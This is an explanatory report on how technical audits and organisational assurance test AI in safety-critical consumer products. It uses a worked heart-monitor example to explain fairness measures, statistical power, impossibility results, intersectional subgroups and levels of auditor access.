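# Audits and assurance of AI in safety-critical consumer products: what they test and what they miss

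## What an audit tests and what assurance certifies

AI models now brake cars, check pulses for irregular heart rhythms, answer questions about symptoms and rank patients for extra care. Errors in these products can hurt people or leave them without something they need, and two kinds of check have developed in response. A technical audit tests a model's outputs, data or code against a stated measure, such as the share of pedestrians a braking system fails to detect. Organisational assurance is an outside opinion on whether an organisation's processes and documents meet a standard.

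Many writers and some laws use the words more loosely. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning, and in a law it may refer to a company's assessment of itself or to a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) found the same term used for outside tests by journalists, pre-release checks by a company's own staff, and several things in between. Readers therefore learn very little from a headline that a product "passed an audit" unless they know who tested what, and against which measure.

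This report covers safety-critical consumer applications, meaning products or services that the public uses, or that someone uses on the public, and whose errors can injure people or cut them off from something essential. Examples include emergency braking and models that rank patients for extra care, even though the patients may never learn that such a model exists. Hiring, credit and welfare tools are borderline cases because their errors deprive people of a job or an income rather than injure them, but audits of these tools are among the best documented. Film recommenders fall outside the definition.

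### Scores, thresholds and targets

A hypothetical watch warns its wearer of an irregular heart rhythm. A sensor records the pulse, and a model turns the recording into a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the wearer is to have the condition. A model that scores each person or case this way is a risk model. The maker then picks a threshold, the score above which the system acts. With a threshold of 0.6, a score of 0.7 triggers an alarm and a score of 0.5 does not. The risk model and threshold together make a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, such as "alarm" and "no alarm" in the watch or "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" in a car.

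A lower threshold catches more ill wearers but also gives more healthy ones false alarms. The data can't settle which error is worse, so someone at the company has to decide. Test results also apply only to the model at the threshold tested, so last year's error rates no longer describe the watch if the maker changes the threshold in a software update.

A model's target is the quantity developers train it to predict, which may differ from what users care about. The watch's target might be a cardiologist's reading of an electrocardiogram, while the wearer wants to avoid a stroke. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) points out that most technical audits cover consistency, differences in error rates between groups, and whether documented controls work. A model can do well on all of these even if its target is the wrong one for its users.

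### The measures, on one example

Suppose 10,000 people wear the watch, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. The groups might be men and women, or people with lighter and darker skin. In each group, 10% have the condition. Suppose also that every wearer later has a full heart examination that shows whether they have it (real auditors almost never have this information). The watch detects the condition in 90% of the ill wearers in A and 70% in B, and it gives a false alarm to 5% of the healthy wearers in each group.

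| | Group A | Group B | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wearers | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Ill, alarm (true positives, TP) | 720 | 140 | 860 |
| Ill, no alarm (false negatives, FN) | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Healthy, alarm (false positives, FP) | 360 | 90 | 450 |
| Healthy, no alarm (true negatives, TN) | 6,840 | 1,710 | 8,550 |

All the usual measures are ratios of these counts. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system gets right:

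$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + FN + FP + TN}$$

Overall accuracy is (860 + 8,550) / 10,000 = 94.1%. It is 7,560 / 8,000 = 94.5% in group A and 1,850 / 2,000 = 92.5% in group B, a two-point gap that few buyers would worry about. But a watch that never sounded an alarm would reach 90%, because 90% of wearers are healthy. When the condition is rare, accuracy mostly measures how often the system is right about people who don't have it.

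Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system catches, and the miss rate is the share that it misses:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{miss rate} = \frac{FN}{TP + FN} = 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

The miss rate is 80 / 800 = 10% in group A and 60 / 200 = 30% in group B, so an ill member of B is three times as likely to get no warning.

The false alarm rate is the share of people without the condition whom the system flags:

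$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

This comes to 360 / 7,200 in A and 90 / 1,800 in B, 5% in both. Precision looks at the same false alarms from the side of someone who has just received a warning and wants to know whether to believe it:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

In A, 720 of 1,080 alarms are right, or 66.7%. In B, 140 of 230 are, or 60.9%.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and the observed frequency of the outcome. A risk model is calibrated if, for every score $s$,

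$$P(\text{ill} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

so that among 500 people with a score of 0.2, about 100 turn out to be ill. Suppose the watch displays only two figures, "66% risk" with an alarm and "1.6% risk" without one. For all wearers together both figures are right: 860 of 1,310 alarms are true, and 140 of the 8,690 people without an alarm are ill. Split by group, they are off. In A, 1.2% of wearers without an alarm are ill, and in B 3.4%. So the screen slightly overstates the risk for these wearers in A and is far too reassuring to those in B, whose real risk is about double the figure shown.

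The selection rate is the share of a group that the system selects or flags, rightly or wrongly. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group gives the impact ratio:

$$\text{selection rate} = \frac{TP + FP}{\text{group size}} \qquad \text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

The watch raises an alarm for 1,080 of the 8,000 wearers in group A (13.5%) and 230 of the 2,000 in group B (11.5%), so the impact ratio for B is 11.5 / 13.5 = 0.85.

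US employment regulators apply the four-fifths rule of thumb to this ratio. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they generally treat a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The watch's ratio of 0.85 would pass, although the watch misses ill members of group B three times as often as those of group A.

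The watch could be a good deal worse for B and still pass. B's alarm rate only has to reach 0.8 × 13.5% = 10.8%. False alarms account for 4.5 points of that (5% of the 90% who are healthy). The other 6.3 points must come from the 10% who are ill, which requires a sensitivity of only 63%. B's score would also improve if its false alarm rate rose. If that rate went from 5% to 7.2% and nothing else changed, the watch would be strictly worse for B, but B's alarm rate would rise to 13.5% and its impact ratio to a perfect 1.00.

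The rule is still reasonable in hiring. Everyone who is selected benefits, and although nobody can observe how the rejected applicants would have performed, an auditor can compute a ratio of selection rates. But an alarm helps people who are ill and bothers people who are healthy, and a measure that counts both together cannot distinguish helpful alarms from false ones.

The rule is also losing official backing. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law on discrimination at work, voted 2-1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the selection guidelines that contain it, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review before the vote. The National Law Review, also writing before the vote, reported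 that the regulatory agenda projected an effective date in January 2027 and that, according to the EEOC, other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. The underlying statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, does not change, and auditors can still compute the ratio.

Disaggregation, which means reporting results separately by group, place, job or condition of use, exposed the watch's problem. But if the groups also differ in how common the illness is, several of these measures can conflict.

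### Reliability

The table describes one set of wearers over one period. Reliability is broader and includes accuracy, robustness to changed conditions, and stability over time.

To test robustness, an auditor would repeat the calculation with wearers who are running, are cold or have a loose strap, and see how far sensitivity falls. To test stability, the auditor has to test again later, because the people, the data or the model can change after deployment and make earlier results out of date. This is called drift, and it can happen without anyone touching the software. Suppose the maker starts selling the watch to young athletes, of whom 1% have the condition, and that sensitivity stays at 90% and the false alarm rate at 5%. Of every 10,000 athletes, 90 get a correct alarm and 495 a false one, so precision drops from 67% to 15%. This is one reason auditors value external validation, a test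 on data from places or times that the developer did not use.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which sets out a procedure for audits inside companies, warns that a system can pass ordinary engineering checks as reliable and functional but still fail the ethical expectations its maker has declared. If the watch's maker had promised to serve both groups equally well, it would be breaking that promise even if the watch held its 94.1% in all weathers for ten years.

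### The model and the organisation

An auditor needs watches, recordings and diagnoses to measure the watch's miss rate, while an assurance reviewer needs access to the manufacturer's offices, or at least to its test plans, records of who approved the threshold, and documents showing how complaints reach the engineers.

| | Technical audit | Organisational assurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object | A model or product | An organisation |
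| Evidence | Outputs, data, code | Documents, records, interviews |
| A possible conclusion | The watch misses 30% of ill wearers in group B | The maker tests each release by its written procedure |

Both conclusions in the last row can be true at once. The maker may have a procedure for testing by group, follow it carefully, record the 30% and release the watch with all the required signatures. A company with no real procedures can also produce a good model, but then nobody checks the next update.

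Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, take the distinction between audits and assurance from accounting, where an audit verifies a company's statements and assurance also examines the processes that produce them. They add that audits mostly follow deployment and look for failures, while assurance continues throughout the system's life and is supposed to help fix them. They use "assurance" to cover outcomes as well as processes, so an audit is one large part of it. Organisational assurance in the narrower sense corresponds to what other researchers call a "process audit".

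Their own procedure has a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for each role, a rubric for grading both process and results, and a template for the final report. The team tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. The early results were encouraging on usability and on finding problems particular to each system. Kim and colleagues did not try to establish whether better processes cause better outcomes, which is the question that matters most to a buyer of the watch. They relied on the widely accepted premise that design and governance shape how a system behaves, and said that proper validation would take long studies across several fields. This seems reasonable, but anyone who reads a favourable opinion about a company as good news about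 its product is relying mostly on that premise.

A similar gap appears inside companies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) concerns the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and separates audits of technical and organisational controls, such as monitoring and incident response, from audits of governance, such as who may approve a release. Audits of the controls cannot establish whether releasing the model was the right decision given what it can do, and audits of governance can fail to reflect the technical facts. One attempt to combine the two is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for the watch would have to cite the miss rates and explain why to trust the people who measured them.

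Law tends to focus on the organisational side of auditing. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes the EU's AI Act as an example of a broad view of auditing, because the Act requires developers to maintain data governance, technical documentation and system logs. Some assurance reviews end in certification against a published standard.

### Who does the audit, and when

The watch's maker can audit it, and so can a customer, such as a hospital that tries the watch on some of its heart patients before giving it to more of them. An independent party can also audit it, either on behalf of a regulator or the public or on its own initiative. The maker has the best access but also the strongest reason to want a favorable result. The hospital is concerned with its own patients, and its findings may not hold for patients elsewhere.

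Companies usually pay for their own audits, so independence needs a clear definition. Lam and colleagues consider an auditor independent if it has no contract with the audited company, or if its contract comes with rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. They count outside contractors without such safeguards as internal. They also want an audit to end in a pass-or-fail determination against public criteria, whereas an impact assessment can end in an open-ended list of risks.

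Their paper describes two ways of getting to that determination. In direct assessment the auditor runs the tests. In indirect verification the company runs them and submits the evidence, and the auditor judges whether the work was sound. Lam and colleagues built their procedure on indirect verification, which is cheaper on a large scale and spares auditors from having to judge their own testing, though they concede that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping. (Most of them work at BABL AI, a company that performs such audits, so they know the practice well and have a stake in it.)

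Indirect verification makes it harder to tell an audit from assurance. The report contains the company's own measurements of a model, and the auditor vouches for how the company obtained them. For the watch, an auditor could truthfully confirm that the maker measured 94.1% accuracy according to plan. The report would reveal the 30% miss rate only if the criteria require miss rates by group.

The timing of an audit affects what it can find. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* places the internal audit during development and before launch, when the maker can still collect more recordings from group B or move the threshold. An audit after launch can find problems that appear only in real use, such as loose straps and, eventually, drift. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (2021) recommends technical audits at both stages, and the only strong objection is the cost.

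### What the auditor can see

An auditor with only query access can submit inputs and observe outputs. For the watch, that means buying a few and wearing them, or feeding recorded pulses to the software. The auditor can then measure alarm rates and calculate the impact ratio from them. Measuring sensitivity requires recordings with known diagnoses, and the result applies only to those recordings. A random sample of wearers would also have to be large, because only about two in 100 are ill members of B.

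With outcome data, the auditor can link alarms to what later happened to the wearers and fill in the whole table for real users of the product. This is the first level at which the auditor can measure the threefold difference in missed cases among them.

Access to the model and its training data helps explain the difference. The auditor might find that few training recordings came from group B, or that the scores of B's ill members cluster just below the threshold, and could then test a remedy. The auditor still needs outcome data, because the code alone would not reveal the miss rate.

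Researchers disagree over whether outsiders who can only query a system are auditing it. *Opening AI's black box* (Scheffler, 2026) reports that Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, defines an AI audit as a way to learn how a system works "without direct access to the internals of that system". By contrast, Lam and colleagues require formal access. They hold that outsiders without it can draw attention to flaws but are not conducting an audit in the conventional sense. Outsiders do not need the company's permission, but formal access lets auditors check what the company would rather not show.

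In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how greater access affects an audit's accuracy. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, each with a known gap between its average predictions for two groups. They trained a second network as an auditor to estimate the gap using 4 to 100 queries. At the lowest level of access, the auditor received only the classifier's predictions. Higher levels added the raw scores and then the hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of the computation. With a moderately large auditing network, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is probably because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it.

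The results changed in another experiment, where the developer sometimes cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only predictions did no better than chance at detecting this, however many queries it made. Access to raw scores and access to hidden layers each improved detection. These were toy classifiers with five input features, so the exact figures won't carry over to a heart monitor, but the reasoning probably will. However, it applies to selection rates, such as the 13.5% and 11.5% in the example. To check miss rates, an auditor also needs to know who was ill, which access to hidden layers doesn't reveal.

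Some proposals grade audits by both access and time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance for the most advanced AI developers. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks querying several versions of one system and see a little non-public information. At the next level, they spend months or longer, examine part of the system's internals and extensive internal documents, and interview staff. Higher levels are meant to justify more confidence in the audit's conclusion.

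### From housing tests to legal duties

Algorithm auditing grew out of tests for discrimination as well as accounting, which explains why so many audits are about discrimination. According to Head and Metaxa's *AI Auditing*, activists began visiting housing providers in the 1940s to see whether people of colour received equal treatment. Social scientists later used letters instead of visits. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented applications. Those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Like a query-only audit of an algorithm, the method varies one attribute and counts the responses, without access to how the employer decides.

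Around 2010 researchers began to audit software. Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues described five designs for auditing online platforms: reading the code, questioning ordinary users, collecting results automatically ("scraping"), running fake accounts ("sock puppets"), and recruiting many real people to run the queries. Later audits examined products with more serious consequences. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined risk scores for criminal defendants and set off a long dispute over which measure of fairness was right. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face analysis worked less well on darker-skinned women. A follow-up in 2020 found that services improved only at the companies the researchers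 had contacted.

Head and Metaxa identify New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 as the first US law to make such audits compulsory. It requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits of them. The EU's AI Act followed in 2024, requiring assessments of high-risk uses before deployment, though Ragnedda and Ruiu note that a political agreement has since postponed those requirements while officials complete the standards and guidance. The Berkman Klein Center's *Auditing AI* (2026) announces an open-access MIT Press handbook by Sandvig, Metaxa and nine others on how to conduct, read and act on audits. The early auditors chose their own questions and often worked without the company's consent. Under a law like New York's, the legislature and its regulators choose the measure beforehand, and the company hires the auditor.

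## What numbers and access can prove about fairness

### How many people a comparison takes

The watch's auditor had 10,000 wearers and a full heart examination for each of them. Most auditors have far less data, and in a small sample a gap between groups can be due to chance. Suppose the auditor had found only 20 ill people in each group, and the watch had caught 18 in A and 14 in B, giving the same sensitivities as before, 90% and 70%. A watch with a true sensitivity of 80% in both groups would produce a difference at least this large more than one time in ten.

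Statisticians decide in advance how much of this risk to accept. The significance level is the chance of reporting a gap when there is none, and power is the chance of detecting a gap that exists. The usual choices are 5% and 80%. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, trace the 80% to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who treated a false finding as about four times as serious as a missed one and offered this as a default for behavioural research. That weighting is hard to defend for a heart monitor, because a missed gap can harm wearers, while a false finding only means the maker has to run another study. Still, an audit that falls short of even these usual levels is weak.

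The sample size follows from these two choices. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the true sensitivities in two groups, and let the auditor test $n$ ill people from each. The observed difference then varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation, the standard error, of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

If the watch worked equally well for both groups, the observed difference would exceed 1.96 standard errors in one direction or the other only 5% of the time, so the auditor reports a gap when the difference is larger than that. If there is a true gap, observed differences scatter around it, and 80% of them lie above the true gap minus 0.842 standard errors. For 80% of audits to detect the gap, it must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.842 = 2.802 standard errors wide. Setting $|p_1 - p_2| = 2.802 \times SE$, squaring both sides and solving for $n$ gives

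$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For sensitivities of 90% and 70%, this is 7.85 × 0.30 / 0.04, or about 59 ill people per group. For 90% and 85%, it is 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 683. (The *Statistical primer* on power calculations uses a slightly different formula, which pools the two groups in the first step and gives 62 and 686.) Detecting a gap a quarter as wide takes almost twelve times as many people, mostly because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

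These are ill people, and the auditor usually has to examine many healthy ones to find them.

| Sensitivities | Ill people per group | People per group if 10% are ill | Random sample of users if the group is 3% of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% and 70% | 59 | 590 | 19,700 |
| 90% and 85% | 683 | 6,830 | 228,000 |

The last column somewhat overstates the sample needed. A random sample of 228,000 users would contain far more than 683 ill people from the other 97%, which would give a very precise estimate of sensitivity for that majority. The audit would therefore need only about 410 ill members of the small group, which reduces the sample to about 136,000. Recruiting directly from the small group is much cheaper. The auditor could also start from patients whom a hospital has already diagnosed, but they may be sicker than the average ill wearer, and their illness may be easier for the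 watch to detect.

The 10,000 wearers in the example were more than enough to detect a 20-point gap. If the watch's sensitivity in group B had been 85%, the gap would have been 5 points, and a test with the same 800 ill people in A and 200 in B would have detected it only about 45% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes 683 ill people per group, and detecting it 90% of the time takes 914. Naqvi and colleagues also advise a stricter significance level when there are several comparisons. An auditor who splits the 5% level equally among ten comparisons needs about 1,160 ill people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

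Measuring even one group takes many people. In a worked example about detecting fractures on X-rays, *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* calculates that estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points takes 692 patients when 20% of patients have a fracture. Medical datasets that look large often include too few minority patients for estimates this precise. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* describes a dataset of 20,413 people, including 1,584 Black and 508 Asian patients, used to predict acute kidney injury. A random sample of 511, the minimum that one standard calculation recommends for building a model, would include about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients, and only some of them would have the injury.

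A report of "no significant difference" may mean very little. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, notes that it can arise because there is no difference or because the study was too small to detect one, and that statistics alone can't distinguish the two. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested this on synthetic patients across 16 diseases, whom they divided in 15 ways, such as by income or insurance. For each division, they counted how many diseases showed a significant gap. This count followed the size of the gap only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap the sample could have detected. An audit report can include that smallest detectable gap with very little extra work, and readers need it to interpret a finding of no significant difference.

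### When one group is ill more often

In the watch example, 10% of each group was ill. Many conditions are more common in some groups than in others, and in those cases no amount of data can make all the measures equal.

The reason is a piece of bookkeeping. Let $p$ be the prevalence, meaning the share of a group that has the condition, $m$ the miss rate and $v$ the precision. Out of $N$ people, $pN$ are ill, and the system catches $pN(1-m)$ of them. A precision of $v$ means that for every correct alarm there are $(1-v)/v$ false ones. Multiplying gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the $(1-p)N$ healthy people gives the false alarm rate $f$:

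$$f = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot (1-m)$$

Chouldechova (2017) used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to show that two groups with the same precision and different prevalences can't have both the same miss rate and the same false alarm rate. Suppose both groups have a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 20%, but 10% of the first group and 20% of the second are ill. The false alarm rate is (0.1/0.9) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.8 = 5.9% in the first group and (0.2/0.8) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.8 = 13.3% in the second. Even without any engineering mistake, healthy people in the second group are more than twice as likely to get a false alarm.

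The maker can move the gap somewhere else. Here are three versions of the system for the second group, each of which matches the first group on two measures:

| Measures that match the first group | Precision | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision and miss rate | 60% | 20% | 13.3% |
| Precision and false alarm rate | 60% | 64% | 5.9% |
| Miss rate and false alarm rate | 77% | 20% | 5.9% |

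The middle row would be terrible for a heart monitor, because it equalises false alarms by failing to warn almost two thirds of the ill people in the group with more illness. In the bottom row, an alarm is right 77% of the time for one group and 60% for the other, so although this row looks best, a doctor who knew these figures would have reason to take the same alarm less seriously in patients in the second group.

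Chouldechova studied COMPAS, the risk score for criminal defendants that ProPublica examined in 2016. ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were correct. In the data, which covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups and COMPAS missed the same share of reoffenders in each, that difference alone would make the false alarm rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which widened the gap. Chouldechova found a substantial imbalance even with a higher threshold for "high risk" than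 ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about the scores themselves, so changing the threshold does not avoid it. The result concerns three fairness conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, ill people have the same average score in both groups, and healthy people also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if illness is equally common in both groups or the model predicts perfectly.

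A few lines of algebra show why. Let $x$ be the average score of healthy people and $y$ the average score of ill people, the same in both groups. In a calibrated group the average score of all members equals the prevalence, so

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad (1-p)\,x = p\,(1-y)$$

If $y$ is less than 1, then $x/(1-y) = p/(1-p)$. The left side is the same for both groups, so the prevalence must be too. The only other possibility is $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, where every ill person scores 1 and every healthy person scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system that nearly meets all three conditions must be close to one of these two cases. The result applies to human judges and doctors as well as software, because the proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced.

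These theorems explain only gaps that come from differences in prevalence. The maker of the watch can't use them to explain a 30% miss rate in group B, because both groups have the same prevalence. Small differences in prevalence force only small gaps. With prevalences of 10% and 11%, and precision and miss rate as above, the false alarm rates are 5.9% and 6.6%. An auditor who knows the prevalences can calculate roughly how much of a gap the difference accounts for and ask the maker about the rest.

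Somebody still has to choose which measure to equalise. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The standard reply to the impossibility results is therefore that the choice is moral and the people responsible should make it openly. The consequences of an alarm are a good guide to which measure matters most. Chouldechova considers a court that gives longer sentences to high-risk defendants. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is the difference in their false alarm rates multiplied by the extra time, so false alarm rates matter greatly. If a high score brought extra help instead, the main worry would be the people the model missed.

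Roy and colleagues apply the same reasoning in hospitals. For early warnings of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they would compare miss rates at a fixed alarm rate, because each hour of delay in treating septic shock is associated with a drop in survival of roughly 7.6%. With a model that predicts death in hospital, the concern is that a false alarm can lead doctors to discuss end-of-life care with a family too early. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, agree that the choice of measure depends on the clinical use, and they focus on calibration. These choices are all defensible, but a company that chooses after seeing the results can often find a measure on which its product looks fair, so an audit should state the measure and the reason for it before the test.

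### Combinations of groups

Even with an agreed measure of fairness, someone has to decide which groups to compare. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a model that selects all the Black men and white women and nobody else. The model selects half of each race and half of each sex, but no Black women or white men, so the disparity appears only when race and sex are considered together.

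| Selection rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Audits by race and by sex both find a selection rate of 50% in each group, which gives an impact ratio of 1.00, although the model never selects a Black woman. The same thing can happen with errors. If these selections were alarms for an illness equally common in all four groups, the miss rate would be 50% for each race and each sex, but 100% for Black women and white men.

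There are too many combinations to test them all. With $d$ yes-or-no attributes there are $2^d$ combinations, so ten attributes make 1,024. If the 10,000 wearers of the watch were spread evenly over these, each combination would have about ten wearers, one of them ill. Finding 683 ill people in every combination would take about seven million wearers. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that the usual measures become meaningless in such small groups, because they reduce each group to a single figure that is mostly noise.

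Kearns and colleagues do not regard sample size as a large obstacle. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as unfair. Their measure multiplies a group's gap by its share of the population, so a large gap in a tiny group counts for little, and an auditor needs much less data to rule out a violation. This is sensible for judging a model overall, but members of the tiny group might reasonably object.

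Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated combination of attributes is computationally hard. Even with simple kinds of groups, it is as hard as a learning problem that no method can solve both quickly and every time. In practice, ordinary machine learning methods often do well on it. Kearns and colleagues used such methods on a dataset about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, and trained models with nearly equal false alarm rates over a very large family of groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) objects that such searches still end in a yes-or-no verdict based on noisy estimates.

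In a small enough group, no result could count as evidence of unfairness. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calls this the "no-power" zone. Suppose a model turns down 40% of all applicants. In a group of ten, it must turn down at least eight for a test at the 5% level to find the group disadvantaged. In a group of three, even refusing all three is not enough, because chance would produce that result 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time.

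*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) measured how the chance of detecting a fairness gap rises with the size of a subgroup. Its test detected the same planted gap of 0.15 in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five members, and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling a subgroup "unresolved" when the data can't confirm a gap, and publishing the raw difference, the number of people and the smallest detectable gap alongside that label. An auditor can then collect more data or merge similar groups, or a regulator can set a rule that doesn't depend on statistical significance. "Unresolved" seems clearly better than "passed", though companies that pay for audits will probably prefer "passed".

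### When nobody recorded the group

The calculations so far require the auditor to know which group each person belongs to. A watch manufacturer probably has its customers' names and addresses but not their ethnicity, which many people would refuse to give. Auditors without this information sometimes guess each person's group.

A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames with figures on where people live:

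$$P(\text{group} \mid \text{surname, area}) \propto P(\text{group} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{area} \mid \text{group})$$

Suppose half the people with a certain surname belong to group A and half to group B, and a wearer with that surname lives in an area that is home to 0.01% of all members of A and 0.04% of all members of B. The odds are 0.5 × 0.04 to 0.5 × 0.01, or four to one, so the method gives an 80% probability that the wearer belongs to B. An auditor who assigns all such wearers to B will misclassify about one in five. The method also assumes that, within each group, surname is unrelated to where people live. Marriage, adoption and mixed ancestry cause further errors. Names and addresses also don't reveal skin tone, which may be what affects an optical sensor's readings.

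Random errors of this kind make a gap look smaller. Suppose the ill wearers whom the auditor assigns to B are 80% B and 20% A, and those assigned to A are 95% A and 5% B. If the true miss rates are 30% for B and 10% for A, the auditor will observe 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26% for B and 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 30% = 11% for A. The observed gap is 15 points instead of 20, so detecting it takes about 102 ill people per group instead of 59.

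An auditor who knew the error rates could correct for this if the errors were random, but often they aren't. The method recognises members of B most easily when most of their neighbours also belong to B, and those people may be poorer or sicker than other members. If the watch works especially badly for them, the auditor will overestimate the gap, and if it works better for them, the auditor may miss the gap entirely. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) cite research by Nathan Kallus and colleagues to support the claim that such stand-ins are unreliable for measuring disparities.

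The other option is to work with the existing labels and report carefully what is missing. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits that compare several ways of making a model fairer and then recommend one. The models predicted outcomes such as income and employment from US census survey data. Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels while training and adjusting the models, but kept them for measuring the results. The experiment shows how missing labels affect the recommendation, but not how much less accurate they make the measured gaps between groups, which is the bigger problem for someone auditing a finished product.

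Tomar found that hiding labels changed the audit's recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. Keeping every label and rerunning the audit with a different random seed changed it in 53.8%, though part of that figure is sampling noise because the reruns also drew different samples of people. Without the second figure, a reader would have blamed the missing labels for instability that the audit had anyway.

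Combinations of race and sex showed a similar pattern. One way to make a model fairer is to give each group its own threshold so that error rates match. In 94.2% of the cases where this narrowed a gap by race or by sex, it also widened the gap between combinations of the two or reduced accuracy for the worst-served combination. Among the versions accurate enough for an auditor to recommend, the figure was 61.7%. Reruns of an unadjusted model gave 55.0%, so the difference between these two figures could be noise. A more robust finding was that the method reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-served combination, so it made the groups more equal largely by making the model worse for everyone.

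Tomar proposes nine items for an audit report. Three describe the comparison: the candidate models, the rule for choosing between them, and which candidates gave identical predictions. Three help readers judge whether a result is more than noise: the same figure from a rerun with complete labels, the share of labels available, and whether labels are missing more often in some groups. The other three are the gaps for combinations, the accuracy for the worst-served group, and which group that is and how often it changes between reruns. None of this requires the company to collect more demographic data, so cost is a poor excuse for leaving it out. Tomar has not yet tested the list with regulators or other intended readers.

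### What each kind of access adds

Zaccour and colleagues tested how much worse an audit becomes when a company hands over poor data. They audited two models, one that predicted reoffending, using records of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and one that predicted whether people had public health insurance, using survey records of 221,702 low-income New Yorkers. They first ran the best audit the data allowed, repeating it on 100 random splits, then degraded the data and checked whether the auditor would still reach the same conclusion.

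There were three levels of access. At the lowest, the auditor received only the counts of correct and incorrect predictions for each group. At the next, the auditor had individual records together with the model's predictions. At the third, the auditor had individual records but no predictions, and had to build a replica of the model from a description. At all three levels, the auditor also knew the true outcomes and everyone's race, which is a generous assumption.

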